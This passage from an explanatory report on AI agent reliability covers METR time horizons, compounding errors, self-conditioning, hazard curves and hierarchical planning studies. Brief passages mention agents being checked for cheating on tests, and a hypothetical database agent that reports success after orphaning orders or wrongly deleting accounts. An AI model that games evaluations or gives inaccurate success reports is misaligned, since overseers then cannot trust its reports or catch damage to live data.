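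How consistent an agent needs to be depends on whether a person reviews its work before it takes effect. In the researchers' example, an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant whose work is reviewed, but would be unacceptable running alone.

### METR's time horizons

METR measures how long a task an agent can complete. It first described the method in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, an early version of the study by Kwa, West and colleagues. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it has a 50% chance of completing. An agent with a two-hour horizon may take far less than two hours to finish a task that takes a person two hours.

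METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. For the rest it estimates how long a person would need. It then runs the agent six times on each task, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. Finally, it fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task. The curve can be written as

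P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the probability is one half.

The same curve gives the 80% horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds 80% of the time. Setting the probability to 0.8 gives *t* = *h* × 4^(−1/β). In the 2025 study, 80% horizons were roughly a fifth as long as 50% horizons.

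Higher standards shrink the horizon much further. If the same curve held all the way up, the five-hour agent would reach 99% reliability only on tasks that take a person about a minute and a half. This is an extrapolation and could be badly wrong, since a fitted curve is least dependable at its ends. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could spoil the result. It does expect them to grow at a similar rate, since the 50% and 80% horizons have. (The slope of the curve also bears on the hazard, the chance of failing at the next moment given no failure so far.)

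An agent's chance of success varies widely between tasks near its 50% time horizon. METR looked at tasks near GPT-5's horizon, those that took people between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on the mixed ones, its pass@1 would be 50% and its pass^8 about 33%, compared with a pass^8 of 0.4% if it had a 50% chance on every task. Much of the uncertainty in a time horizon is therefore about which tasks an agent can do, and a user could learn some of that by trying the agent out.

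### The latest horizons, and the limits of the test

In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* gave new estimates from a larger set of tasks.

| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | 2 hours 1 minute | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
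| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |

By these figures, the horizon of the leading models has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, or about every 89 days counting only models since 2024. Progress is so fast that the failure of an agent from 2024 is poor evidence about agents now.

The individual estimates are less certain than the trend. METR's estimate of GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes when METR changed its tasks and testing software. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting a mistake in its statistical model had lowered its estimates for recent AI models by up to 20%. Estimates for older models changed less. METR explains that such statistical choices affect the results more as AI models come to solve nearly all of the tasks in the set.

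Saturation is a problem because METR can only locate a model's 50% horizon if it has tasks on both sides of it, including ones the model fails. Of the 228 tasks in the set, only 31 would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. By January 2026, the latest models could do all but a few of the tasks. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

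The problem remained in November, when *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a METR report on public models, described capabilities as "getting harder to measure". The strongest agents may be able to do more than the older horizons indicate.

METR's time horizons don't show how well an agent handles a vague request. The tasks are self-contained and well specified, mostly in software, and a program can score them. Agents do worse on messier work. The human times also come from people new to the task, who are slower than an employee who knows the system. An agent with an eight-hour horizon therefore may not be able to do a day's work for a company, even half the time.

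### Evidence from late 2026

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) covers tasks that the company's researchers gave its agents during ordinary work. Of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents completed 46% without help.

The 46% average again hides large differences between tasks. According to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), agents succeeded at 79% of the work of monitoring training runs, in which a new model learns from data, but failed at 75% of the complex coding for inference, the software that runs a finished model for its users. A manager who knew only the average would trust agents too little with monitoring and too much with inference code.

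These figures do not measure consistency, because researchers don't normally give an agent the same job eight times. The Rundown AI says an earlier OpenAI report, from September, showed that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention. It also says the success charts left out uncertain outcomes. Leaving those out could make agents look better than they are if most of them were failures.

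## Why does success fall as the chain of steps grows?

A longer task gives an agent more chances to go wrong, so its success rate falls with length even if every step is equally hard. People usually mean this by "errors compound". The simple calculation of this effect assumes that the agent stays equally accurate throughout and never repairs a mistake, but experiments from 2025 and 2026 contradict both assumptions.

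### The compounding formula

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, its steps are independent, and one wrong step ruins the task. Its chance of getting through *t* steps is

P(success) = *p*ᵗ

Setting this equal to a required success rate *s* and taking logarithms gives the longest chain the agent can complete at that rate:

*t* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*)

With 99% accuracy per step, ln(0.5) / ln(0.99) gives about 69 steps at even odds. With 99.9% accuracy, the figure is about 693.

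| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

People often use the formula to argue for pessimism. Yann LeCun made similar assumptions in a 2023 talk, where one slide called models that write one token at a time "doomed". *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) draws the opposite conclusion. A rise in accuracy from 99% to 99.9% looks negligible on a test of single steps, but it makes the longest feasible chain ten times longer.

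Repairing mistakes has the same effect as avoiding them. If an agent errs on 1% of steps but notices and fixes 90% of those errors, only 0.1% of its steps leave an unrepaired error. It then has an even chance of completing 693 steps, ignoring the extra steps that the repairs take. Some errors cannot be repaired, such as deleting a live database that has no backup.

*Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (Pai and Xian, 2026) describes a demanding test that gives an idea of how accurate each call in a long chain must be. In it, gpt-oss-120b, an open model from 2025, had to compute a digital fingerprint of a short text through 196 tool calls, each of which depended on exact numbers from earlier ones. An agent with 99% accuracy per call would succeed 14% of the time. On the better of two hosting services, the model was right in 21 of the 34 runs that produced an answer (62%), which implies an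 accuracy of about 99.75% per call.

But another 71 runs on that service produced no answer, because the model looped or stopped early, or the researchers aborted the run. Counting them all as failures lowers the success rate to 20% and the implied accuracy to 99.2%. Nearly half of the 71 ended within the first 24 calls, more than a constant error rate would produce.

### A task with the plan supplied

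Sinha and colleagues tested whether accuracy stays constant, using a task that requires no planning. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn the model received one word, looked up its number, added it to a running total and reported the new total. Because the researchers supplied both the plan and the knowledge, a wrong total meant the model had failed to carry out the plan.

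The main test used Qwen3 and Gemma3, models from 2025 with between 4 and 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and had them answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the smallest got the first step right almost every time, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, was more likely than not to have made a mistake by turn 15. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, it would not have reached that point until turn 69. Its accuracy per turn must have averaged about 95% or less, and it declined over the course of the task.

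Larger models stayed accurate for more steps, although the smaller ones could already do a single step. The difficulty of each step also matters. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) used the same range of Qwen3 models but had them add one to a counter, writing down the value and reading it back each time. The models kept the counter correct over lengths at which they had failed to keep the running total.

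### Self-conditioning

Over many turns, the model's input gets longer and accumulates more of the model's own mistakes. To separate the effects of length and errors, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of errors, then measured its accuracy at turn 100.

Even with an error-free history, accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level, which suggests that length alone does some harm. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors in the history rose. The researchers call this self-conditioning, a model's tendency to make more errors when its input contains its own earlier errors. They suggest that it happens because models are trained to predict likely text, and a history full of wrong totals makes another wrong total more likely.

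Making models bigger solved only the length problem. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when their history was clean, but they still got worse as errors were added. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) also found separate effects of length and earlier errors within long written answers. The accuracy of the whole answer so far had about twice the effect of the accuracy of its last ten statements, so old mistakes can still do harm.

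Self-conditioning begins only after an error, so it cannot lower the chance of a flawless run. It matters when the agent could still recover from a mistake, because it makes the agent's later steps less accurate. The compounding formula's assumption that errors are never repaired is therefore more realistic than it first appears.

There is some evidence of the same pattern in agents. Sinha and colleagues reviewed failed runs annotated by other researchers, and judged that roughly 20% of failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld resembled self-conditioning. In one such run, a shopping agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that judging which steps are correct in these tasks is subjective.

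### Reasoning before answering

Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on did not self-condition, even when every answer in their history was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may have trained the models to produce correct results instead of likely continuations. The input also left out the reasoning from earlier turns, so the models may have processed each turn independently.

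Reasoning also let models do far more in a single reply. The researchers gave each model a list of words all at once and searched for the longest list it could add up with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176 words, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without reasoning, even the much larger DeepSeek-V3 could not handle more than six. If its error rate was constant, GPT-5, which is now more than a year old, made about one mistake in 10,000 steps.

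Other evidence suggests that reasoning does not fully protect a model from earlier mistakes in its context. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) showed 11 reasoning models one or two wrong solutions to a problem, told them to check these drafts and asked for a new solution. On hard questions from four mathematics competitions, one wrong draft cut the average accuracy of gpt-oss-20b from 51% to 18%. GPT-5 fell only from 86% to 83%, and Gemini 3 Pro from 96% to 94%. Each competition supplied only 10 to 21 questions, so these small drops are weak evidence.

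In tests on open models, labeling the draft as wrong generally did not restore the lost accuracy. On an arithmetic puzzle, the models' new solutions were still structured like the wrong draft. Cheng and colleagues took the drafts from a few of the open models, so most models saw another model's mistakes. A wrong solution to the same problem is probably also more likely to mislead a model than a wrong total from many turns ago.

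A model that usually solves a problem can still fail when its input contains earlier mistakes. *Pigeonholing* (2026) compared how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved each of a set of spatial puzzles with and without two wrong earlier answers in its input. The rank correlation between the two sets of success rates was only 0.52, so the model's success on a puzzle without the errors only partly predicted its success with them.

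Simpler fixes helped little in the running-total test. When Sinha and colleagues told the models to recheck the total on every turn, Gemma3 improved at first but then ran out of space in its context window. The Qwen3 reasoning models barely improved and sometimes made mistakes while checking. Taking a majority vote over several answers helped Gemma3 only slightly.

### Long inputs and lost information

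Chen and colleagues distinguish the number of steps in a task from the length of the model's input, which can stay short if the harness condenses it. Models often use a long input less well than a short one. Pai and Xian cite research from 2024 and 2025 in which models overlooked information in the middle of a long text, and by about 32,000 tokens many scored less than half of what they had scored on short texts. Cutting the history is an obvious remedy, and Sinha and colleagues found that Gemma3 12B lasted longer when it saw only its most recent turns. This worked because, in their task, the latest total contains everything the next step needs.

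*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) reports the opposite result. The study analysed 10,664 trajectories from nine models, most of them small or dating from 2024. In one comparison, the models performed the same operations with either their full history or a shortened version that kept the current state. Each doubling of the number of steps cut the odds of success by about 36% with the full history and by half with the shortened one.

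Mittal concludes that success falls because of the number of steps, not the length of the input. The experiment doesn't establish this, because shortening the history also removed the model's earlier work. A longer input may still reduce success, but by less than losing that work does.

In Pai and Xian's experiment, gpt-oss-120b's success collapsed when the model stopped receiving its earlier reasoning on later turns. Putting the same text in the visible part of its messages did not help, and the model usually failed within the first 12 to 24 calls. Cutting history is therefore safe only if the harness keeps what later steps depend on, in a form the model can use. An agent cleaning a customer database can forget its row counts, but it still needs to know which tables it has finished and which accounts it must not touch.

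### From steps to a half-life

Few real tasks come with a count of their steps, so Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, applied the compounding idea to METR's tasks by measuring their length in human working time. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025), he proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of work, which is called a constant hazard. The chance of success then falls with task length in the way a radioactive substance decays, and the agent's 50% time horizon is its half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-hour task would have a 25% chance of completing a two-hour task.

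If an agent's risk of failing is the same in every minute of a task (a constant hazard), then its 80% horizon, the length of task it completes 80% of the time, is 0.32 times its 50% horizon. Its 99% horizon is about one seventieth of its 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had measured an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close enough to 0.32, given the noise in the data.

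Human results fitted the theory less well. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant hazard would give them a 0.4% chance on a 12-hour task, but they succeeded more than 20% of the time. (Ord's paper gives 6.25% instead of 0.4%, an arithmetic error that understates the gap.) Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting their mistakes, or that the curve might combine results from people of different ability.

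In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the constant-hazard hypothesis. A new analysis had fitted METR's data with a more flexible formula, the Weibull curve:

P(success) = exp(−(*t*/λ)ᵏ)

Here λ sets the time scale and *k* sets how the hazard changes over time. The hazard is constant when *k* is 1, falls when *k* is below 1 and rises when *k* is above 1. Estimates of *k* were about 0.6 for most agents and 0.37 for people. Newer agents had a lower hazard overall than older ones, but nearly the same *k*.

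METR's logistic curve fits the data about as well as the Weibull curve. For an agent with a 50% horizon of five hours, the three curves give similar success rates for tasks of about that length but very different rates for short tasks.

| Curve | Success on a ten-hour task | Longest task at 80% success | Longest task at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 25% | 1 hour 37 minutes | 4 minutes 21 seconds |
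| Weibull, *k* = 0.6 | 35% | 45 minutes | 16 seconds |
| METR's logistic, with an 80% horizon one fifth of the 50% horizon | 36% | 1 hour | 1 minute 27 seconds |

Ord concludes that 99% horizons, the task lengths at which agents succeed 99% of the time, are "deeply uncertain". These horizons matter most to a company that wants to leave an agent unsupervised.

### Why a horizon curve cannot show a falling hazard

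An agent's hazard can seem to fall as tasks get longer, even if it is constant within each task. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 15 minutes on hard tasks and four hours on easy ones, and half of all tasks are hard. It would succeed on 45% of one-hour tasks and 36% of two-hour tasks. If all tasks were equally hard per minute, the two-hour rate would be the square of the one-hour rate, about 20%. It is higher because nearly all the agent's successes at either length are on easy tasks.

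Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025, and Zhao worked it out mathematically in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026). If a curve has METR's logistic shape and its 80% horizon is less than a quarter of its 50% horizon, the hazard within each task could be falling, constant or rising. METR's 80% horizon has been roughly a fifth of its 50% horizon, so its curve doesn't show which is true.

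Running the same task several times helps show how much an agent's success depends on the task and how much on chance during the run. In Zhao's model, an agent is as likely to succeed in both of two runs of a task of length *t* as in a single run of a task of length 2^(1/*k*) × *t*.

When the hazard is constant, *k* is 1, and an agent is as likely to succeed twice in a row on a one-hour task as once on a two-hour task. In the example above, the agent succeeds on 36% of tasks in both cases. Repeated runs therefore reveal that the hazard is constant, which the single-run curve did not show.

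Zhao applied this method to METR's data and found no clear evidence of a falling hazard for any model. In METR's older release, the estimates pointed to a rising hazard for all five leading models. The newer release gave weaker support for a rising hazard. When Zhao compared only runs from different batches, the hazard appeared to rise for three of five leading models. When Zhao kept only the tasks on which METR had timed people, it did not clearly rise for any of ten models.

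### The same steps inside a longer task

Even with repeated runs, this method assumes that the first hour of a ten-hour task is as easy as a separate one-hour task. Testing this assumption requires giving an agent the same task at two lengths and checking its work at the same point in each.

Zhao tested Qwen3-8B, with reasoning switched on, on chains of arithmetic. At each step the model multiplied the last result by one listed number and added another. It attempted 100 chains eight times each, in a 24-step version and a 48-step version that began with the same 24 steps. It got those 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole task, but in only 573 of 800 when another 24 followed.

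In a replication, most of the extra errors came shortly before step 24. On steps 19 to 24, Qwen3-8B had a failure rate of 1.8% when the task ended at step 24 and 13.4% when it continued to step 48. Zhao traced most of the overall effect to the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, although they added only 144 tokens, far fewer than the inputs in most research on long contexts contain.

Another open model, gpt-oss-20b, showed a larger drop: its accuracy on the first 48 steps fell by 31.5 percentage points when the task grew from 48 steps to 96. Longer lists caused about half of the drop, and asking for more steps seems to have caused much of the rest.

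When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B steps 25 to 48 as a new task, starting from the correct intermediate result, its error rate returned to the level of a short task. The model could do those steps more reliably on their own than within the longer task. The experiment used small models on one kind of arithmetic, so the size of the effect may be very different for a leading agent on real work. But it shows that a long task can be harder from early on, which a pass or fail result at the end would not reveal.

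### How fast success falls depends on the task

*Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) is the largest comparison across kinds of work. It covers 10 open models, from Llama 3.1 8B to DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2.5, on 396 tasks over 23,392 runs. With a standard ReAct loop, average success was 76% on tasks that would take a person up to five minutes, but 52% on tasks that would take two hours or more. The table gives average scores with partial credit, where 1 means the agent completed every part of the task.

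| Kind of work | Up to 5 minutes | 5 to 30 minutes | 30 minutes to 2 hours | 2 hours or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Web research | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Document processing | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

Success on document processing barely declined as tasks got longer, probably because even tasks that take a person a long time can require few steps from an agent. Khanal and colleagues estimate that document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only 4 to 8 tool calls, compared with 15 to 25 for software tasks of the same length. Human working time is therefore an imperfect measure of how many chances an agent has to fail.

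The figures do not support the researchers' further claim that success falls faster than compounding predicts. The researchers assume that tasks of 30 minutes to two hours take about four times as many steps as the shortest ones. On that assumption, eight of the ten models did better than compounding predicts.

They also tested a memory scaffold that let the agent save notes and inserted them into its input at every step. On tasks of 30 minutes or more, it made six models worse and had little effect on the other four. Kimi K2.5's partial-credit score fell the most, by 0.14. The researchers attribute the declines to the extra steps and text that the notes required. Their harness stopped any run that used more than 120,000 input tokens, so the notes may have caused some runs to end early. The result is evidence against this simple kind of note-taking under a tight token limit, but it is weaker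 evidence about better-designed memory.

Mittal recorded a much steeper fall on a task in which the agent had to follow a hidden chain of links, inspecting one at a time. Seven of the nine models always succeeded on two-link chains, but none succeeded more than 33% of the time on 16-link chains. Qwen2.5-72B scored 100% at four links, 87% at eight and 13% at sixteen. Under the compounding formula, 87% at eight links would imply 76% at sixteen, so something besides compounding must have contributed to the drop. The models tested, which included GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, don't represent current agents, but the results show that a model can do well on chains of one length and fail on most chains twice as long.

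Across all of Mittal's tasks, a compounding curve was the best fit for 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. But in long runs, accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last third, so a good fit does not prove that the error rate is constant. Mittal's projections for other benchmarks are unreliable. An average accuracy of 61% per step compounds to 2% success over eight steps, but Mittal projects 42%.

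### Does splitting a long task help?

Khanal and colleagues recommend dividing a long task into short ones and restarting the agent for each. They call this the most effective way to improve reliability, but they did not test it. They inferred it from the gap between short and long tasks, assuming that a series of short tasks would succeed as often as a single one.

The compounding formula contradicts that assumption. DeepSeek V3 succeeded on 92.9% of the shortest tasks, so it would complete four of them in a row about 74% of the time, but it succeeded on 79.8% of the longest tasks without splitting them.

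Splitting can help much more if someone checks each part before the next begins. With a perfect check and one independent retry, DeepSeek V3 would complete each short task 99.5% of the time and all four 98% of the time. The real gain would be smaller, because an agent that fails a task once is more likely than average to fail it again.

*LEAD* (2026) did test splitting on algorithmic problems and puzzles. Isolating each reasoning step improved reliability more than just shortening the context. Zhao's restart from step 25 also worked, but it used an intermediate result already known to be correct. Puzzles and arithmetic have clear boundaries between steps and exact answers to check, which loosely defined work often lacks.

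### What "errors compound" explains

Because the risk of failure compounds with each step, an agent that is dependable for ten steps may not be for a hundred, and a small gain in accuracy can greatly increase the length of task an agent can complete. Ord notes that if the hazard halved every seven months, the 50% and 80% horizons would both double in the same time, which is close to what METR had found by early 2025.

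Compounding errors do not explain why an agent fails the same task every time. GPT-5 failed every attempt at about a third of METR's tasks near its horizon, which suggests that it lacked some ability those tasks required or that the tasks were faulty. Compounding also does not predict which errors will make a task fail, or how many the agent will correct. Chen and colleagues leave open whether any general theory can predict reliability on long tasks.

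The formula is least useful when the goal is unclear. If an agent cleaning up a customer database wrongly decides to delete inactive accounts, raising its per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% would only make it more likely to finish deleting them.

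## Does planning in levels make agents more reliable?

Planning in levels can greatly raise an agent's success rate, but mainly when the plan fits the system the agent works on and the agent notices when a subtask has failed. A poor plan can be worse than none. In *Plan-and-Act* (Erdogan, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a trained web agent's success rate fell from 37% to 24% when it was given an untrained planner.

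Most of the large gains were measured on models from 2023 and 2024, so current agents may benefit less. The studies also measure average success, not consistency.

### Three ways to plan the same job

Suppose an employee asks an agent to merge duplicate customers in the company's database. The orders table identifies customers by ID number, so deleting a customer record can leave orders that no longer match any customer. The employee doesn't know this, and the agent has no information about it.

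In the simplest design, plan-then-execute, the model writes the whole plan before it has looked at the database:

1. Find customers with the same name and email address.
2. In each pair, choose the older record to keep.
3. Delete the newer record.
4. Report the number of deletions.

The executor then works through the list. At step 3, a well-designed database rejects the deletion because some orders still refer to that customer. An agent with a fixed plan can't continue, so many systems add replanning, in which the planner uses the results so far to rewrite the remaining steps. But if the database has no rule against such deletions, all four steps run without an error, and the agent reports success even though some orders now refer to customers that no longer exist.

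The second design is interleaved planning, the ReAct pattern. The agent might list the tables, notice the orders and move them to the older record before deleting anything. It can use every new fact, but each step requires another model call, and the agent has no overall plan to keep it on task.

Prasad, Koller and colleagues (2023), in *ADaPT*, proposed a third design, which splits a task only after the executor has failed at it. In simplified form:

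```
adapt(task, level):
    if level > limit: return failure
    if executor(task) reports "task completed": return success
    subtasks, logic = planner(task)     # usually 3 to 5 subtasks
    run adapt(subtask, level + 1) on the subtasks
    return success if the results satisfy the logic
```

In the database task, the executor first attempts the whole merge. When the database rejects a deletion and the executor reports "task failed", the planner splits the job into finding the pairs, moving the orders and deleting the newer records. If only moving the orders fails, the planner splits only that step further.

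The planner joins subtasks with AND if all of them must succeed, or with OR if one is enough. OR suits searches, such as looking for a missing phone number in the customer table or, failing that, in the delivery records.

### Retries help only if the agent notices failures

A hierarchy should help because each subtask is shorter, the executor has less text to keep track of, and after a failure the agent can repeat one part instead of the whole job.

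Shorter subtasks help mainly because the agent can retry each one separately. The compounding formula implies that splitting up the job does little without those retries. The table shows the chance that an agent completes a 60-step job, either whole or in six groups of ten, if it gets each step right 99% of the time and steps and retries are independent.

| Design | Agent notices every failure | Agent notices half of its failures |
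|---|---|---|
| One attempt at the whole job | 55% | 55% |
| Whole job, with one retry | 80% | 67% |
| Six subtasks, with one retry each | 95% | 72% |

Splitting the job adds 15 percentage points if the agent detects every failure, but only 5 if it detects half of them. The calculation also assumes that a failed attempt does no lasting damage, which may not be true on a live database.

ADaPT relies on the executor to judge its own success. In the text games that Prasad and colleagues used, this judgement closely matched the true result, but those games give clear feedback after each action. If the database accepted the bad deletions without returning an error, the executor would probably report "task completed", so ADaPT would never call the planner.

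The method worked well where failures were visible. Prasad and colleagues used GPT-3.5 for both planning and execution. They tested it on ALFWorld's household tasks, WebShop's simulated store and TextCraft, a game they built in which the agent makes items from recipes.

| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop | TextCraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 43.3% | 32.0% | 19.0% |
| Fixed plan, then execution | 43.3% | 17.0% | 27.0% |
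| Reflexion, which retries the whole task | 57.5% | 35.0% | 32.0% |
| ADaPT | 71.6% | 44.0% | 52.0% |

ADaPT made about as many model calls as Reflexion, so extra attempts don't explain its lead. The fixed plan did better than ReAct only in TextCraft, perhaps because a recipe already determines the subtasks. It roughly halved the agent's success in WebShop, where the agent has to write its plan before seeing any search results.

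ADaPT also used more levels of planning on harder tasks. For TextCraft items whose recipes had two levels of ingredients, it used an average of 1.9 levels of planning and raised success from 26.9% to 78.2%. For three-level recipes, it used an average of 2.8 and raised success from 1.8% to 38.7%, though it still failed most of them.

### Less text to track

Hu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *HiAgent*, used subgoals to organise an agent's memory. The model states a subgoal and works on it with all the recent steps in view. Once it judges the subgoal complete, it summarises those steps and the harness replaces them with the summary. At any moment, the memory therefore contains

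(g₀, s₀, g₁, s₁, …, gₙ, aₙ₀, oₙ₁, …)

where each g is a subgoal, each s is the summary of a finished subgoal, and the final a's and o's are the actions and observations for the current one. The model can also ask the harness to restore the details of an earlier subgoal.

After the agent merges the duplicate customers, for example, a one-line summary such as "merged 212 pairs, skipped 9 with conflicting phone numbers" could replace hundreds of queries. If the summary omitted the nine skipped pairs, later steps could treat the table as free of duplicates. The agent could recover the details, but only if it had some sign that they were missing.

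Hu and colleagues first released HiAgent in August 2024. They tested it with GPT-4 Turbo on five kinds of task, including stacking blocks, mixing cocktails and playing text adventures. Its average success rate was 42%, compared with 21% for an agent that kept its full history, and its input was about 35% shorter. Success at changing a tyre rose from 10% to 60%, but success at moving objects between rooms stayed at 50%.

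A further test compared the effects of the subgoals and the shorter memory. Stating subgoals while keeping the full history raised success by 30 percentage points, and hiding the finished steps added another 20. Both seem to matter, but the test was probably small, because all the success rates are multiples of 5%, as they would be with 10 or 20 tasks of each kind. Removing the summaries lowered success by 30 points, but removing both the summaries and the option to restore details lowered it by only 20, which suggests a lot of noise.

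Khanal and colleagues tested a note-taking harness that added text at every step, and it made most of their models worse on long tasks. HiAgent removes text, which may explain why it helped.

### A planner has to know the system

Plan-and-Act separates the levels more completely by using two copies of a model, one trained to plan and the other to execute. Asked to follow the top contributor to a project on the code-sharing site GitHub, the planner writes two steps: open the list of contributors, then find and follow the top one. The executor turns each step into clicks. After every action, the planner rewrites the rest of the plan, so it can add the contributor's name once the executor has found it.

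Few examples of good plans for websites exist, so Erdogan and colleagues generated their own. They had an agent attempt many tasks and kept the attempts that another model judged successful. For each one, GPT-4o then wrote a plan that could have produced the agent's clicks, which tied the plan to actions that work on that website. GPT-4o also wrote 10,000 more plans in the same style, and another 5,000 for the kinds of task the planner had failed.

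The researchers tested the system on 165 web tasks, using Llama 3.3 70B for both roles. The table shows results with their best-trained executor.

| Planner | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 37.0% |
| Untrained | 23.6% |
| Trained on 1,113 plans | 20.6% |
| With plans from the new successful attempts | 30.3% |
| With 10,000 generated plans | 39.4% |
| With 5,000 targeted plans | 43.6% |
| With replanning after every action | 53.9% |
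| With written reasoning before each plan and action | 57.6% |

Erdogan and colleagues think the untrained planner did harm because its plans did not suit the websites and confused the executor. The same planner raised an untrained executor's score from 9.9% to 14.2%. A rough plan may help an untrained executor but mislead one already trained on the websites.

Even the best fixed plan improved on the result without a planner by less than seven points. Replanning after every action added another ten points, the largest single gain after training, but it requires an extra model call for each action, which the researchers acknowledge is slow.

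The rise from 37.0% to 57.6% doesn't measure the effect of hierarchy alone. The agent without a planner had no access to the 15,000 generated plans and wrote no reasoning before acting. With the same extra training and reasoning, that agent might have closed part of the gap.

### What goes wrong between the levels

A planner and an executor can each act sensibly and still fail because they disagree about the situation. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, studied this with current models in two grid games, Sokoban (pushing boxes onto targets) and MiniGrid (following instructions in a small world). The planner and executor saw the same picture, and each reported the important facts, such as where a box stood, in a fixed format. A program then compared the two reports.

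In 85% of failed runs, the planner and executor disagreed at least once. The executor departed from the plan in 31.1% of failed runs, and weak planning or execution appeared in only 8.4%. The 85% figure may partly reflect how common disagreement is in all runs. When GPT-5.6-sol filled both roles, they still disagreed at 41.6% of handoffs. At that rate, a run with five independent handoffs would have a 93% chance of at least one disagreement, whether it succeeded or failed.

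Better evidence comes from controlled tests in which Li and colleagues gave executors subgoals that were impossible to carry out, for instance because something blocked the way. In its first reply, GPT-5.6-sol returned the subgoal to the planner in only 0.4% of cases, compared with 94.5% when the researchers added the relevant facts about the situation. Replanning on demand cannot work if the executor doesn't detect that it needs a new plan.

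The researchers also gave both models the true state of the game. With GPT-5.6-sol planning and GPT-5.6-terra executing, disagreements fell from 61.9% of handoffs to 7.3%, and success rose from 47.2% to 84.1%. This corrected the models' mistakes as well as their disagreements, so agreement may account for only part of the gain. But success also rose when the researchers showed the two models only where their reports conflicted, without giving them the true state. In MiniGrid, this raised the same pair's success rate from 38.6% to 54.4%.

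Much of this disagreement came from reading images. When Li and colleagues described the game in text instead, the share of handoffs in which GPT-5.6-sol disagreed with itself fell from 41.6% to 2.5%, and Claude Opus 5's share fell from 26.5% to 9.6%. An agent that reads a database as text would probably have fewer such disagreements, though its planner and executor could still interpret "duplicate customer" differently.

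Dividing the roles can also lower performance. Li and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen3-VL model both as a single ReAct agent and as a planner and executor, with the same training budget. The single agent did better in all four games at both model sizes. On Sokoban, the larger model scored 60.1% as a single agent and 50.7% with divided roles. Training on examples of the two roles resolving their disagreements raised the divided system's score to 66.9% or more.

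### How detailed should a plan be?

More detailed plans leave the executor less to work out, but they also add handoffs and guesses. Prasad and colleagues kept ADaPT's plans to a few steps for this reason. A ten-step plan for putting a clean mug on a desk depends on a guess about where the mug is, and a wrong guess can make all the later steps fail.

Chen and colleagues describe a 2026 study that found the same problem in agent harnesses. Splitting tasks more aggressively did not always help, because the instructions for a step could stop matching what the executor needed. Another 2026 system, PIVOT, drafts a plan and revises it by repeatedly trying it out. The PIVOT paper reports that plans written before any contact with the environment often break constraints or leave out checks. Trying out a plan is safe on a copy of a database but not on a live one, where the first trial could delete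 records.

When there are too many possible actions to list, a planner can work with general types of action. Chen and colleagues cite research from 2025 that took this approach. A plan for the database might include the step "resolve each conflict between two records" and leave the exact queries until the agent has seen the conflicts. But a vaguer step requires more judgement from the executor and is harder to check for completion.

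### Full plans against single steps

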